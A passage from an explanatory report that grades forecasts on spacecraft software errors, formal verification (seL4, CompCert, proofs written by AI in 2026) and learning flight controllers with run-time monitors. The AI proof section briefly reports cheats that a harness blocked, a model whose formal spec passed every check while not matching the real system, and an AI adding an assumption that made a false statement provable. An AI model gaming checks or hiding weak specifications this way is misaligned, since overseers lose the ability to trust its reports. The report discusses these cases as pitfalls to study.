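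Lowry said that nobody had validated the model. Its exponent came from data on cost and time, so he had to assume that the number of errors grows at the same rate. Its starting level depended mainly on three missions. Software errors probably destroyed Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander, whereas Mars Pathfinder's error made its computer restart and lose some data. "Critical error" therefore covered both errors that end a mission and errors that only interrupt it.

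Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* classifies 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023. A catalogue of accidents alone cannot show whether Lowry's formula is right, because testing it would also require the size of each program and a list of the missions that had no serious errors.

### Curiosity's record

The Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in August 2012, carried far more code than Lowry's 200,000-line threshold, though published counts differ. *Coverity analyzes 2 million lines of mission-critical flight software for defects* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2012) reports that engineers ran a commercial checking tool on more than 2 million lines. Durusau, a blogger, copied a figure of 3.8 million from a slide by Gerard Holzmann, who designed Spin and worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Lowry's formula gives about 15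 critical errors for 2 million lines, 19 for 2.5 million and 31 for 3.8 million.

Part of the uncertainty is which lines to count. Programs generated much of Curiosity's code, and people wrote over a million lines by hand. Lowry argued that, in theory, the number of errors should depend on how much people write. But he warned that this does not hold for critical software if the generator introduces its own errors. Counting only a million handwritten lines would reduce the prediction to about six.

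Curiosity's worst software trouble began in February 2013, six months after landing. *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly*, an entry in NASA's lessons-learned collection, traces it to a faulty chip in the flash memory. Several software tasks froze, and the main computer could no longer switch itself off to let the batteries recharge. A watchdog timer should have restarted the computer, but the software kept resetting the timer. The rover would have run out of power within three to six days. Controllers on Earth bypassed the flight software and switched to the backup computer within 16 hours of the first error message. They later restored the main computer, using only half of its flash memory.

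The fault began in hardware, but errors in the software made it a threat to the mission. The backup computer had the same software and the same type of memory, so it might have failed the same way. Pre-flight testing had erased the memory only about 12 times, and the fault appeared after 38 more erasures.

Less dangerous problems followed. In March 2013 the rover suspended work again while deleting old files, and Spaceflight Now reports that controllers traced this to a software bug. Holloway and colleagues describe another anomaly that the team patched in 2014 and a file system fault in 2016. By October 2022 the rover had driven 29 kilometres and was still working, and the project had approved 56 bug fixes for its next major software release, although that total does not separate critical bugs from minor ones.

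The prediction's accuracy depends on what counts as a critical error. No software error had ended the mission. One incident would probably have ended it without help from Earth, and at least four interrupted normal work or needed a patch. These totals are all well below 15, although some serious errors may never have been triggered.

### Why the projection cannot be graded

Lowry's warning applied only if methods did not improve, but they did. Curiosity's developers used all four of the ways he had listed to reduce the danger: controlling complexity, generating code automatically, finding more errors before flight, and tolerating the errors that remained.

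The developers adopted coding rules based on the errors that had harmed earlier missions. One rule required a provable limit on how many times each loop could repeat. Four automatic analysers examined the code every night. Between 2008 and 2012, reviewers discussed about 10,000 comments from colleagues and 30,000 reports from these tools, and about 84% of them led to changes. The software ran 120 tasks in parallel, and the developers used Spin to check critical parts of it. For one 45,000-line module, they built a 1,600-line model by hand. They rechecked the file system after every change, a routine that Remote Agent had lacked. The file system deserved this attention because, as Reeves and Neilson describe, a flash memory problem had cut off communication with an earlier rover, Spirit, for several days.

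To tolerate remaining errors, the team left thousands of small internal checks on during flight. If one failed, the rover normally entered a safe state and waited for instructions. During the landing, the backup computer ran a simpler version of the landing program so that it could take over if the main computer failed, but it was not needed.

By Lowry's arithmetic, tools that catch 90% of the critical errors in a 2.5-million-line program would reduce the expected number from 19 to 1.9, and tools that catch 99% would reduce it to 0.19. Curiosity's record is therefore as consistent with a correct formula and very effective tools as it is with a formula that was too pessimistic from the start. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require a similar mission built with the methods of 2002, which no agency would fund.

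The projection therefore cannot be scored, because its condition did not hold. Lowry was right that spacecraft programs would keep growing. He was also right to expect better tools. He had reported that the amount of code one person could model-check in a day rose from 30 lines in 1997 to 1,000 in 2002. Even at the higher rate, one person would need about ten working years to check 2.5 million lines, which helps explain why Curiosity's developers used the method only for critical parts. The next mission on Lowry's list was a robotic flight to bring back Martian soil and rock. NASA planned to launch it around 2009, but no spacecraft had returned a Martian sample by December 2026.

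### Control from Earth

Specialists around 2000 also expected distance to make close human control impractical. Pecheur noted that a signal can take up to 20 minutes to reach Mars, and wrote that robotic explorers would have to navigate, diagnose their own faults and do some of their science independently. Controllers at the time told a rover to roll ten metres in a given direction. Lowry expected them to tell future rovers to cross a kilometre towards a rock formation beyond the horizon.

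NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite was an early success for on-board decision-making. From 2004 until the satellite retired in 2017, its software searched new images for events such as volcanic eruptions and rescheduled later observations to follow them. The software let the satellite respond quickly and reduced the work of ground staff. Distance was not the reason for its autonomy, since the satellite orbited the Earth.

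Mars rovers gradually took over much of their own driving. Perseverance landed in 2021 and drove 17.7 kilometres in its first Martian year (almost two Earth years). Its navigation software assessed the ground for 88% of that distance. Curiosity can also choose some scientific targets without waiting for instructions. According to Holloway and colleagues, Curiosity's newest software was designed to process images while the rover moves, which should make each step of a drive about 50% faster.

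People on Earth nevertheless kept close control of the missions. They chose the destinations and most of the scientific work, and they could intervene when the software failed. Curiosity survived in 2013 because controllers could bypass its flight software entirely. Controllers can't steer a rover in real time with a 20-minute signal delay, but they have plenty of time to rescue one that has several days of power left.

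Neither Pecheur nor Lowry gave a date or said how much independence would fulfil their forecasts, so the forecasts cannot be scored. They were largely right about rover driving, but the stronger claim, that close control from Earth would become infeasible, had not come true for Mars rovers by December 2026.

AI has also begun to change the work of ground staff. In December 2025, Perseverance completed two drives, totalling about 450 metres, along routes that Anthropic's model Claude had planned from images of the terrain. Claude ran on Earth, and JPL engineers checked the commands in a simulation before sending them. This kind of planning could reduce the staff's workload, which was one of NASA's original reasons for wanting autonomy, without giving the rover more freedom to act.

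## Proving ordinary programs correct, 2003 to 2026

The organisers of the Asilomar workshop doubted that anyone could verify even normal systems. Those systems are the easier case, because people write the programs line by line and can usually say what each part is for. By 2009 researchers had proved an important compiler and an operating-system kernel correct, but the work was too slow for most projects. In 2025 and 2026 AI systems began to write the proofs, and much of the remaining difficulty shifted to stating what a program should do.

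### Hoare's challenge

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. In January 2003 Tony Hoare, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, proposed a compiler that would also prove a program correct before anyone ran it. Programmers would define "correct" mainly through assertions, which are conditions that must hold at a given point in the program. In *The Verifying Compiler*, Hoare described building such a compiler as an old challenge that researchers had abandoned in the 1970s, and argued that faster machines and better proof tools had made it feasible.

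*seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, gives a small example of what proof adds to testing. A program divides x by y if x is smaller than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Two tests, x = 4 with y = 2 and x = 8 with y = 16, execute every line without error. But if x is 0 and y is −1, the program divides by zero. A verifying compiler would have to prove that neither divisor can ever be zero. It would fail, and the programmer would learn of the fault without thinking of the right test.

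Hoare thought that a challenge of this kind might take 1,000 person-years of research over ten years or more, but at first he set no deadline. In *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research* (2005), he hoped that researchers could "perhaps" succeed by about 2020, fifty years after Jim King first proposed the idea. Because he had also described what success would look like, his challenge is easier to grade than most statements from the period.

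In April 2007 the challenge became a research programme. In *The Verified Software Initiative*, Hoare, Misra and colleagues (2007) said that researchers would "attempt to construct over the next fifteen years" a comprehensive theory of programming, a coherent set of tools that could handle industrial software, and a collection of realistic verified programs that could replace unverified ones. They warned that the project "may well fail", so these are goals rather than forecasts. They also listed unreliable funding as a threat. The National Science Foundation (2006) had awarded $59,973 for drawing up the roadmap, less than the cost of one of Hoare's 1,000 person-years at many universities, including overheads.

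Hoare and colleagues wrote in the manifesto that within fifteen years the main ideas of verification "will have filtered into the mainstream". This reads like a forecast, but nobody can score it because they did not say how many programmers or projects would count as the mainstream.

### CompCert and seL4

The French computer scientist Xavier Leroy built CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, and proved that it translates programs faithfully. He used Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant in which a person writes a proof in a formal language and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step. The version Leroy described in 2009 took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

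CompCert's theorem covers only source programs whose behaviour the C language defines. It also assumes that Leroy's mathematical descriptions of C and of the processor are correct, and it doesn't cover the tools that turn the compiler's output into an executable file. Within those limits, a programmer who has proved that the source code has some property can rely on the compiled code having it too.

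A team in Australia completed a larger proof in 2009, for an operating-system kernel called seL4. A kernel here is the core program that controls the machine and on which all other software depends. seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which corresponds closely to individual processor instructions. The proof covered about 7,500 lines of the C.

Klein and colleagues described the kernel at three levels of detail. At the most abstract level, for example, the scheduler may choose any task that is ready to run. The middle level specifies that it chooses the highest-priority task and that tasks of equal priority take turns. The C code implements this with linked lists and pointers. The team proved that the middle level never does anything the abstract level forbids, and that the C code never does anything the middle level forbids. The C code therefore obeys the abstract specification,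 whatever the programs running on the kernel do.

While proving the C code correct, the team found 160 bugs. Testing, early use and static analysis had found only 16 of these. Before that, the team had changed the two specifications about 500 times, roughly half of them because of faults in the design or algorithms.

The theorem holds only if the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the 1,200 lines of start-up code work correctly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that the team later removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the kernel's binary code matches the C code. They did not describe the kernel as secure for every purpose, since security depends on the whole system, including the people who use it.

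The evidence from use is good. seL4's *Fact Sheet* reports no violation of a verified property since 2009. seL4's developers also cite a study in which researchers tested C compilers on randomly generated programs. After about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they had found no case of wrong code being produced.

The seL4 proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into general tools and methods. The kernel has 7,500 lines of C, so the work covered about 375 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, Hoare's 1,000 person-years would have covered 375,000 lines, and proving the Curiosity rover's 2.5 million lines of software would have taken almost 6,700 person-years. The team thought a second kernel would need only six person-years of proof. Even at that rate, Curiosity would have taken 2,000 person-years,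 or more if the difficulty grew faster than the code.

Later changes could also take a lot of work. One new feature altered less than 5% of the seL4 code but broke assumptions used throughout the proof, which took about a person-year to repair. A company that released new software every month could not have worked this way.

### Proof in aviation

Airbus used a method that took less work but proved less. A static analyser examines a program without running it. Most analysers, including those that Curiosity's developers ran every night, look for probable mistakes and may miss some. A team led by Patrick Cousot in Paris designed an analyser called Astrée never to miss an error of the kinds it covers. In November 2003 it took less than an hour and a half to show that the A340 airliner's 132,000-line primary flight control software contained no run-time errors such as division by zero.

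Astrée calculates a range that must contain every value a variable could take. If a sensor reading lies between 0 and 100 and the program divides by the reading plus one, the divisor lies between 1 and 101, so it cannot be zero. The ranges are often wider than necessary, which produces false alarms, so the team had to tune the analyser to Airbus's style of program. The result depends on the sensor readings staying within their stated limits, and a program without run-time errors can still move the rudder the wrong way.

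This proof took far less labour than seL4's, partly because the rules of C already define what counts as a run-time error, so nobody had to write a specification for the aircraft.

Airbus went further on the A380, replacing some tests of individual program units with proofs. In 2011 the aviation standards bodies RTCA (United States) and EUROCAE (Europe) published DO-333, a formal methods supplement to DO-178C, their main software standard. It lets developers meet some objectives with proof instead of testing or review. They must justify their claim that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it could be false, and state and defend their assumptions. They still have to run some tests on the aircraft's actual computer, because a proof about code cannot reveal a hardware fault or an incorrect description of the processor.

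An aviation authority had thus accepted proofs of conventional software, though only for particular properties and programs. seL4's developers say their verification goes beyond what DO-178C requires at its most demanding level. This is their own comparison, not a certificate, which would also require evidence about the development process and the aircraft.

### The goals scored

The table grades Hoare's signs of success at about 2020, and the initiative's three products at April 2022.

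| Goal | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A verifying compiler is a standard tool in a widely used toolset | Partly met | Specialists had such tools, and Microsoft supplied a verifier for device drivers, but most programmers had nothing similar |
| Researchers have verified basic properties of millions of lines of open-source code | Missed | Analysers had searched that much code for errors without proving that none remained |
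| They have verified critical parts more fully | Met | seL4 and some widely used cryptographic code had detailed proofs |
| The work removes thousands of errors from widely used code | Depends on the reading | Bug-finding tools had exposed thousands of errors, but full proofs had not |
| Rival tools check the proofs | Partly met | This happened for some automatic provers, while CompCert and seL4 each relied mainly on one proof assistant |
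| Assertions document the main interfaces | Missed | Most libraries still had only descriptions in ordinary language |
| A comprehensive theory of programming | Partly met | Theories covered most important features, but separately |
| A coherent toolset for industrial software | Missed | Researchers worked with several incompatible tools |
| Realistic verified programs that can replace unverified ones and stay verified | Met | seL4 and CompCert were in use, and their developers maintained the proofs |

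The grade for theory is due in large part to separation logic, which lets a prover reason about one region of memory without considering the rest. A version called Iris, first released in 2015, extends this to programs whose tasks run at the same time and share memory. Many of the errors in Remote Agent involved tasks of this kind. Hoare and colleagues had anticipated the failure to produce a single toolset. Their main scientific risk was that programs might vary too much for experience with one to carry over to the next.

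Researchers met the goals that a small expert team could reach by working on one program for years, but missed most of those that involved large amounts of code or changing ordinary programmers' habits. The doubt at Asilomar about "any degree of success" was therefore too pessimistic for small programs, but about right for large ones over the next twenty years.

### Proofs written by AI

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often produce convincing mistakes. These mistakes matter less in a proof assistant, whose kernel rejects any invalid step. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make formal verification much cheaper and bring it into the mainstream.

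Progress was fast the following year. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) lists earlier automatic systems that proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted in Coq. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an intermediate stage, when Anthropic's coding agent could complete many difficult steps but needed an expert to manage it. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* presented a theorem from seL4 that human experts had proved in three steps but language models failed to prove directly, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof assistant.

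By July, Kan and colleagues had used a general coding agent to prove all 4,257 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, in the four core parts of Iris. It also proved 217 lemmas about the standard libraries of the Rust programming language. The agent had up to 30 attempts at each lemma and received the error message after each failure. A surrounding program blocked cheats such as the command that makes Coq accept a statement without proof. However, people had already chosen and stated the lemmas, and breaking a large proof into suitable lemmas is a considerable part of the work.

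Mathematics gives an idea of the scale that became possible. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. The proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, an open platform that records how the theorems depend on one another and helps agents choose what to prove next. In a smaller experiment on the same platform, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and took three days to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

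These projects translated known proofs into a form that computers can check. Proofs about software usually have no published version to follow, but they too became much larger in 2026. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports the total length, which is 900 times that of the original seL4 proof. The work covered 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls a library. It exposed hundreds of bugs, some of which appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which ordinary testing was unlikely to include.

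*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) described proofs about the software that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines to show that the machine code provides properties such as forward secrecy, which keeps old messages secret if someone later steals a key. Earlier proofs had covered the design of such protocols, but none had connected those guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

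Line counts make the gain look larger than it is. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, notes that mathematicians prefer short proofs, and a machine can easily write a long one. The properties also differ, since the seL4 team proved that a kernel does exactly what its specification requires, which is much more than showing that a library does not crash. Some AI-written proofs also still take a long time to produce. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports 22 proofs about a compression library, which took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days.

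Agents have nevertheless reduced human labour, including in maintenance. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that agents repaired proofs as programmers changed the code, a task that had taken the seL4 team a person-year for one feature. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how agents working in parallel ported CompCert from one proof assistant, Coq, to another, Lean, in six weeks.

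Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, concluded in November that AI had made formal verification mainstream, as Kleppmann predicted. It had become mainstream in the attention it received, but ordinary project engineers did not yet routinely prove their code. AI companies and verification specialists produced the large proofs of 2026 by working on selected programs, which puts those proofs at the stage of demonstration on real systems.

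### The specification becomes the hard part

A proof assistant checks that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't check that the theorem is the one people needed. This was a small problem for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement fits on one line. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matched the version in Lean's main community mathematics library. Most software has no agreed statement of what should be proved.

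The team at Anthropic and Theorem avoided writing specifications by reusing fuzz tests. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A short program called a harness passes each input to the library being tested. Claude proved that the harness and library together would not fail on any input up to a size limit. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the limit as 64 megabytes and a typical program size as 18,000 instructions. If that size is representative, the 239 programs contain about 4.3 million instructions. About six years late, this comes close to Hoare's goal of checking basic properties across millions of lines.

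But a harness uses the library in only one way. It might open a compressed file, unpack it and close it. A proof about that sequence does not cover an application that unpacks two files at once or continues after an error. *Pre-QED* (2026) shows that such proofs can hold even when the library has bugs. It provides new harnesses for 29 libraries, covering every legal use of each one, and presents the proofs as an open challenge. Much of this work would already exist if programmers had documented their interfaces with assertions, as Hoare hoped.

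The Signal proofs have a similar limit. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that they cover a program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library. They also depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. That is three times as many lines as seL4's C code had.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, collect examples of what goes wrong when nobody reviews this material. They work for a company that sells verification, but the examples come from other researchers. One group asked Claude for a formal model of how a particular database keeps its copies consistent. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to the database. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored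 nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

In another example, an AI system translated into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies 3^x by 9. But the system added the assumption that x was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. In a safety proof, assuming that the sensors never disagree could have the same effect if in practice they always differ slightly.

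Hoare had expected this limit. In another version of his 2003 proposal, he wrote that the only restriction on a verifying compiler would be whether formalising the criterion of correctness was worthwhile. AI has greatly reduced the effort needed for verification, but validation still has to be done after a program is proved to meet its specification.

### AI-written specifications

AI can reduce this work too. The Aeneas team used it to keep formal specifications close to the published cryptographic standards and to make theorems easier for people to review, even when that made the proofs longer. Chaudhuri and colleagues had an agent draft specifications under human guidance. As OpenNET reports, Claude proved that compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to its published standard, a more demanding property than not crashing.

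Specifications can also be tested. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A faulty program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, so trying that program shows that the specification should also require the output to contain the original items. An AI system can produce thousands of faulty programs for this purpose. Tolmach and Klaus recommend checking models in a related way, by running the model and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results.

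These methods make errors less likely, but people still have to decide which behaviour is right. AI reviewers are not yet dependable enough to replace them. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI reviewers missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that language models wrote for Rust programs. The liblzma project therefore left the proofs to agents but kept people in charge of the function contracts, which state what each part of the program may assume and must guarantee.

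AI help is most convincing where a written standard or a trusted older program already defines correct behavior, as in compression and cryptography. For a spacecraft's planning software, engineers would first have to agree on what makes one plan better than another. As the participants at Asilomar saw, engineers may not be able to write the requirement for a learned flight controller at all.

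## Learning flight controllers and run-time monitors, 2001 to 2026

NASA encountered the problem of missing requirements on a real aircraft. In the 2000s, its Intelligent Flight Control System project connected a neural network to the controls of a piloted F-15 fighter and let it keep learning in flight. The flights did not lead to certification. Run-time monitors reached everyday service instead, because they allow engineers to leave the complicated controller unverified.

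### Learning in the air

Most flight controllers that adjust themselves use gain scheduling. A gain is a number that sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. Engineers work out gains in advance for many combinations of speed, altitude and configuration, and the flight computer looks up the right set. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, explains that testers can check each set at the condition it was made for. But nobody can make a table of every way an aircraft might be damaged. NASA hoped a network could find suitable settings within seconds of the damage.

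In spring 1999 the F-15 made 15 flights with a network that engineers had trained on wind-tunnel data and that did not learn in flight. The network estimated how the aircraft would respond to its controls, and a conventional algorithm used the estimates to fly. The project planned two later generations that would learn in flight. In the first, an algorithm would measure the aircraft's actual response, and a second network would store how it differed from the pre-trained network's estimates. In the second, a network would correct errors directly, without identifying what had changed.

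NASA's fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) scheduled these tests for early 2003 and early 2004, and included procedures for verifying such networks among the project's three objectives. The project manager, John Carter, told Norris of *Flight International* that a production-like version would fly on a C-17 transport in about 2005 and would cover take-off and landing. The second-generation network first learned in flight in 2006, two years late, when the work was still confined to one experimental fighter.

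Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe the 2006 system in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. The controller compared the aircraft's motion with that of an ideal aircraft given the same stick movements. If the ideal aircraft would pitch up at 5 degrees per second and the real one pitched up at only 3, the conventional part of the controller reacted to the difference and the network added a correction. The network could adjust its weights 80 times a second to reduce the remaining error.

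The team restricted this learning in several ways. The network ignored errors inside a "dead zone", set at 120% of the errors seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres. The team also capped the size of each weight. The pilots flew only within a limited range of speeds and altitudes, and performed only manoeuvres that should keep the load on the structure at or below 70% of its design limit.

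Because the network ran on an experimental computer with no duplicate, the team also built a run-time monitor called a floating limiter. The limiter placed a window around the network's current command. The command could change at any speed within the window, but the window itself could move only slowly. This allowed large corrections if they were gradual and limited sudden ones. If the command stayed at the edge of the window for too long, or crossed a fixed outer boundary, the limiter disconnected the network. This happened a few times when the pilots flew aggressively, but never during normal flying.

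### Mixed results

To imitate damage, the team froze the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. A pilot who pulled back on the stick then got more roll than pitch. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, first with the network off and then with it on, and rated the handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable).

In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement in these ratings. The aircraft generally responded better in pitch, and in one case the network reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%. But the second pilot twice gave sideways control a 7 with the network on. He had experienced pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it swinging.

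The engineers traced the fault to individual weights, which is rarely possible with a large network. One weight had grown until it distorted the roll response. A second weight could have cancelled the effect if its magnitude had risen from 0.15 to 0.5, but it barely changed. The network had a dead zone to stop it from learning from trivial errors. Formation flying mainly involves pitch, so the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating, and this blocked the learning that would have solved the problem. A smaller dead zone would have made the network more sensitive to noise.

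The flights were also a poor measure of how much the network helped, because the pilots improved with practice. The first pilot rated one frozen-tail test 6 for large corrections, then gave the same failure a better rating of 3 on a later flight, with the network off both times. The conventional controller also performed better than expected. Bomben and colleagues add that the system needed extensive tuning in the simulator, which "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". If engineers have to tune a controller for each failure they can think of, they have less reason to expect it to handle failures they did not foresee.

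Research continued on the same aircraft. Burken, Hanson and colleagues describe improved versions of the network in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*.

### Obstacles to certification

By 2008 the FAA had not certified any flight controller that learned in service. Jacklin reports that some developers argued adaptive software could meet every requirement of the existing software standard, DO-178B. Such software is also deterministic in the narrow sense that it behaves identically if it starts from the same weights and receives the same inputs. Jacklin agreed that developers could write all the required documents, but there was no precedent for judging whether those documents were good enough.

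The standard calls for developers to define their tests and pass criteria before they write the code. The F-15 team had found acceptable settings by trial and error. Jacklin thought this was unavoidable in research, but it left later developers without the plan a regulator would want to see.

A learning algorithm also has to reach a good answer quickly. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, describes two ways this can go wrong. An algorithm that always moves in the direction of smaller error may settle on an answer that is better than those close to it but not the best available, and where it settles depends on where it started. Also, once the aircraft is flying well, the controls hardly move, so most of the variation in the data is sensor noise, and the algorithm begins to fit that noise. Engineers can stop the learning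 when errors are small, or move the controls slightly to produce useful data, but both remedies are hard to verify.

Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function, which works rather like a measure of energy. It is positive whenever the aircraft is away from its desired state. If engineers can show that it never increases, the aircraft can't keep moving further from that state. To show this, they need equations for the aircraft, and damage changes those equations. The proof also doesn't establish how fast the aircraft recovers or how close it is to becoming unstable. For conventional controllers, engineers calculate a safety margin to measure how close the aircraft is to instability. The Air Force was looking for an equivalent for adaptive controllers in a programme described in *Formal Methods Activities on the AFRL CerTA FCS CPI Program*.

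Simulation lets testers avoid the equations, but they still have many combinations of conditions to cover. If ten quantities, such as airspeed, weight and sensor noise, can each take five values, trying every combination once takes 5^10 runs, or about 9.8 million. Jacklin still expected high-fidelity simulation to be a large part of any successful case, with search programs directing the runs towards the conditions where stability was falling fastest.

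Aircraft makers often write two different programs for the same job and compare their outputs. This comparison is harder to interpret with learning controllers. Two of them might both recover the aircraft but in different ways, so a disagreement partway through would not show that either had failed.

Jacklin gave no date for overcoming these obstacles. The Air Force came closer to a forecast in 2010, when its chief scientist, Werner Dahm, published a research agenda called *Technology Horizons*. According to FlightGlobal, Dahm thought that methods for verifying autonomous systems might be the most important breakthrough for air power between then and 2030. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he thought nobody could yet verify highly adaptive systems, and that this problem was his highest priority for extra money. *Towards Practical Runtime Verification and Validation of Self-Adaptive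 Software Systems* (Tamura, Villegas and colleagues, 2013) cites the agenda for the estimate that understanding and guaranteeing such systems might take much of the decade, "if not more". That last phrase makes the estimate almost impossible to prove wrong, but its pessimism was justified. When Nguyen (2018) of NASA reviewed the subject in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, there was still no certified adaptive controller for commercial airspace. He listed five gaps, which he took from Jacklin's paper of ten years before.

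### Rushby's case for monitors

Jacklin saw two ways to deal with a controller whose reliability nobody could demonstrate for every failure. Developers could require less of it, or they could put it into service with tools that checked it continuously. Rushby (2008), a computer scientist at SRI International, argued for checking in *Runtime Certification*. He wrote that because conventional assurance had become so effective, accidents seldom happened in the conditions designers had planned for. Adaptive software was meant for unplanned conditions, such as major structural damage, which engineers can't list beforehand. But they can list some things that must never happen, and a monitor can check for those during the flight. The regulator would then accept some of the evidence while the system was running.

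The controversial part was using monitors to catch failures in software that a regulator had already certified. If certification works, such software should not fail, and a monitor only adds complexity. Earlier attempts to make software tolerate its own faults, such as having several teams write the same program independently, had also disappointed. Rushby responded by citing incidents from 2005. In one, a unit that supplied motion data to a Boeing 777's autopilot restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its software was designed for at most one, and the autopilot reacted to essentially random numbers. In another, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel while there was plenty in other tanks, because a fault kept the pumping computer's correct commands from reaching the pumps.

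In the Airbus case the requirements were wrong, so a monitor that checked the software against them would have found no fault. Rushby therefore wanted monitors to check the claims at the top of the safety case, such as the claim that the tank feeding each engine holds a minimum amount of fuel.

A run-time monitor can check only some claims. It can detect that something bad has happened, but not that something good will never happen, because it might still happen later. For example, nothing observed during a flight can disprove the claim "The pumps will eventually run." Adding a deadline often solves the problem, because a monitor can detect a violation of "The pumps will run at least once an hour."

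Rushby also gave an example of a monitor that made an emergency worse. In 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were struggling to recover from a violent upset when their instrument displays went blank. The display system had correctly measured a roll rate above 40 degrees per second, but it treated the reading as implausible and reset itself.

### How a monitor keeps a system safe

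The kind of run-time monitor Rushby had in mind needs a trusted backup to hand control to. He traced similar designs to earlier work, including a 2001 article by Lui Sha on using simple software to control complex software. The design also resembles the wrappers that participants at Asilomar suggested, but it checks where the system is heading as well as whether the system's inputs look familiar.

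For example, a neural network might be flying a delivery drone towards a wall at 20 metres per second. The network is the untrusted controller, and the backup is a simple braking program that can slow the drone by 4 metres per second every second. Each time the network issues a command, the monitor predicts the path the drone would take if it followed the command briefly and then braked. If that path ends short of the wall, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise it switches control to the braking program.

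The monitor has to switch early enough for the backup to work. If half a second passes between the monitor's measurement and the start of braking, the drone covers 10 metres before it begins to slow. Braking from speed v at rate b takes a distance of v²/(2b), which here is 400/8, or 50 metres. It seems the monitor should switch 60 metres from the wall.

But this assumes that the network holds a steady speed during the half second, and nobody has verified the network. If the motors can also accelerate the drone by 4 metres per second every second, it could be travelling at 22 metres per second when braking begins. It would cover 10.5 metres before braking and 60.5 metres while braking, 71 in all. A monitor that waited until the drone was 60 metres from the wall would let it hit the wall at about 9 metres per second. If the drone's measured position may also be wrong by 5 metres, the monitor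 has to switch at 76 metres.

| Speed (metres per second) | Travel before braking (metres) | Braking distance (metres) | Switching distance, including position error (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 60.5 | 76 |
| 40 | 20.5 | 220.5 | 246 |

The engineers still have to verify the sensors, the monitor, the switch and the brakes. They do not need to know anything about the network, because the motors limit the drone's acceleration whatever the network commands. They can retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof, as long as the drone and its surroundings stay the same. However, the monitor will sometimes take over when the network was about to steer the drone away safely. If that happens often, the drone becomes useless, so a good monitor should switch as late as it safely can.

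### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-known monitor of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began putting into service on F-16 fighters in September 2014. It monitors human pilots, who sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious after a hard turn. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the aircraft has almost no room left to recover, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot can override it.

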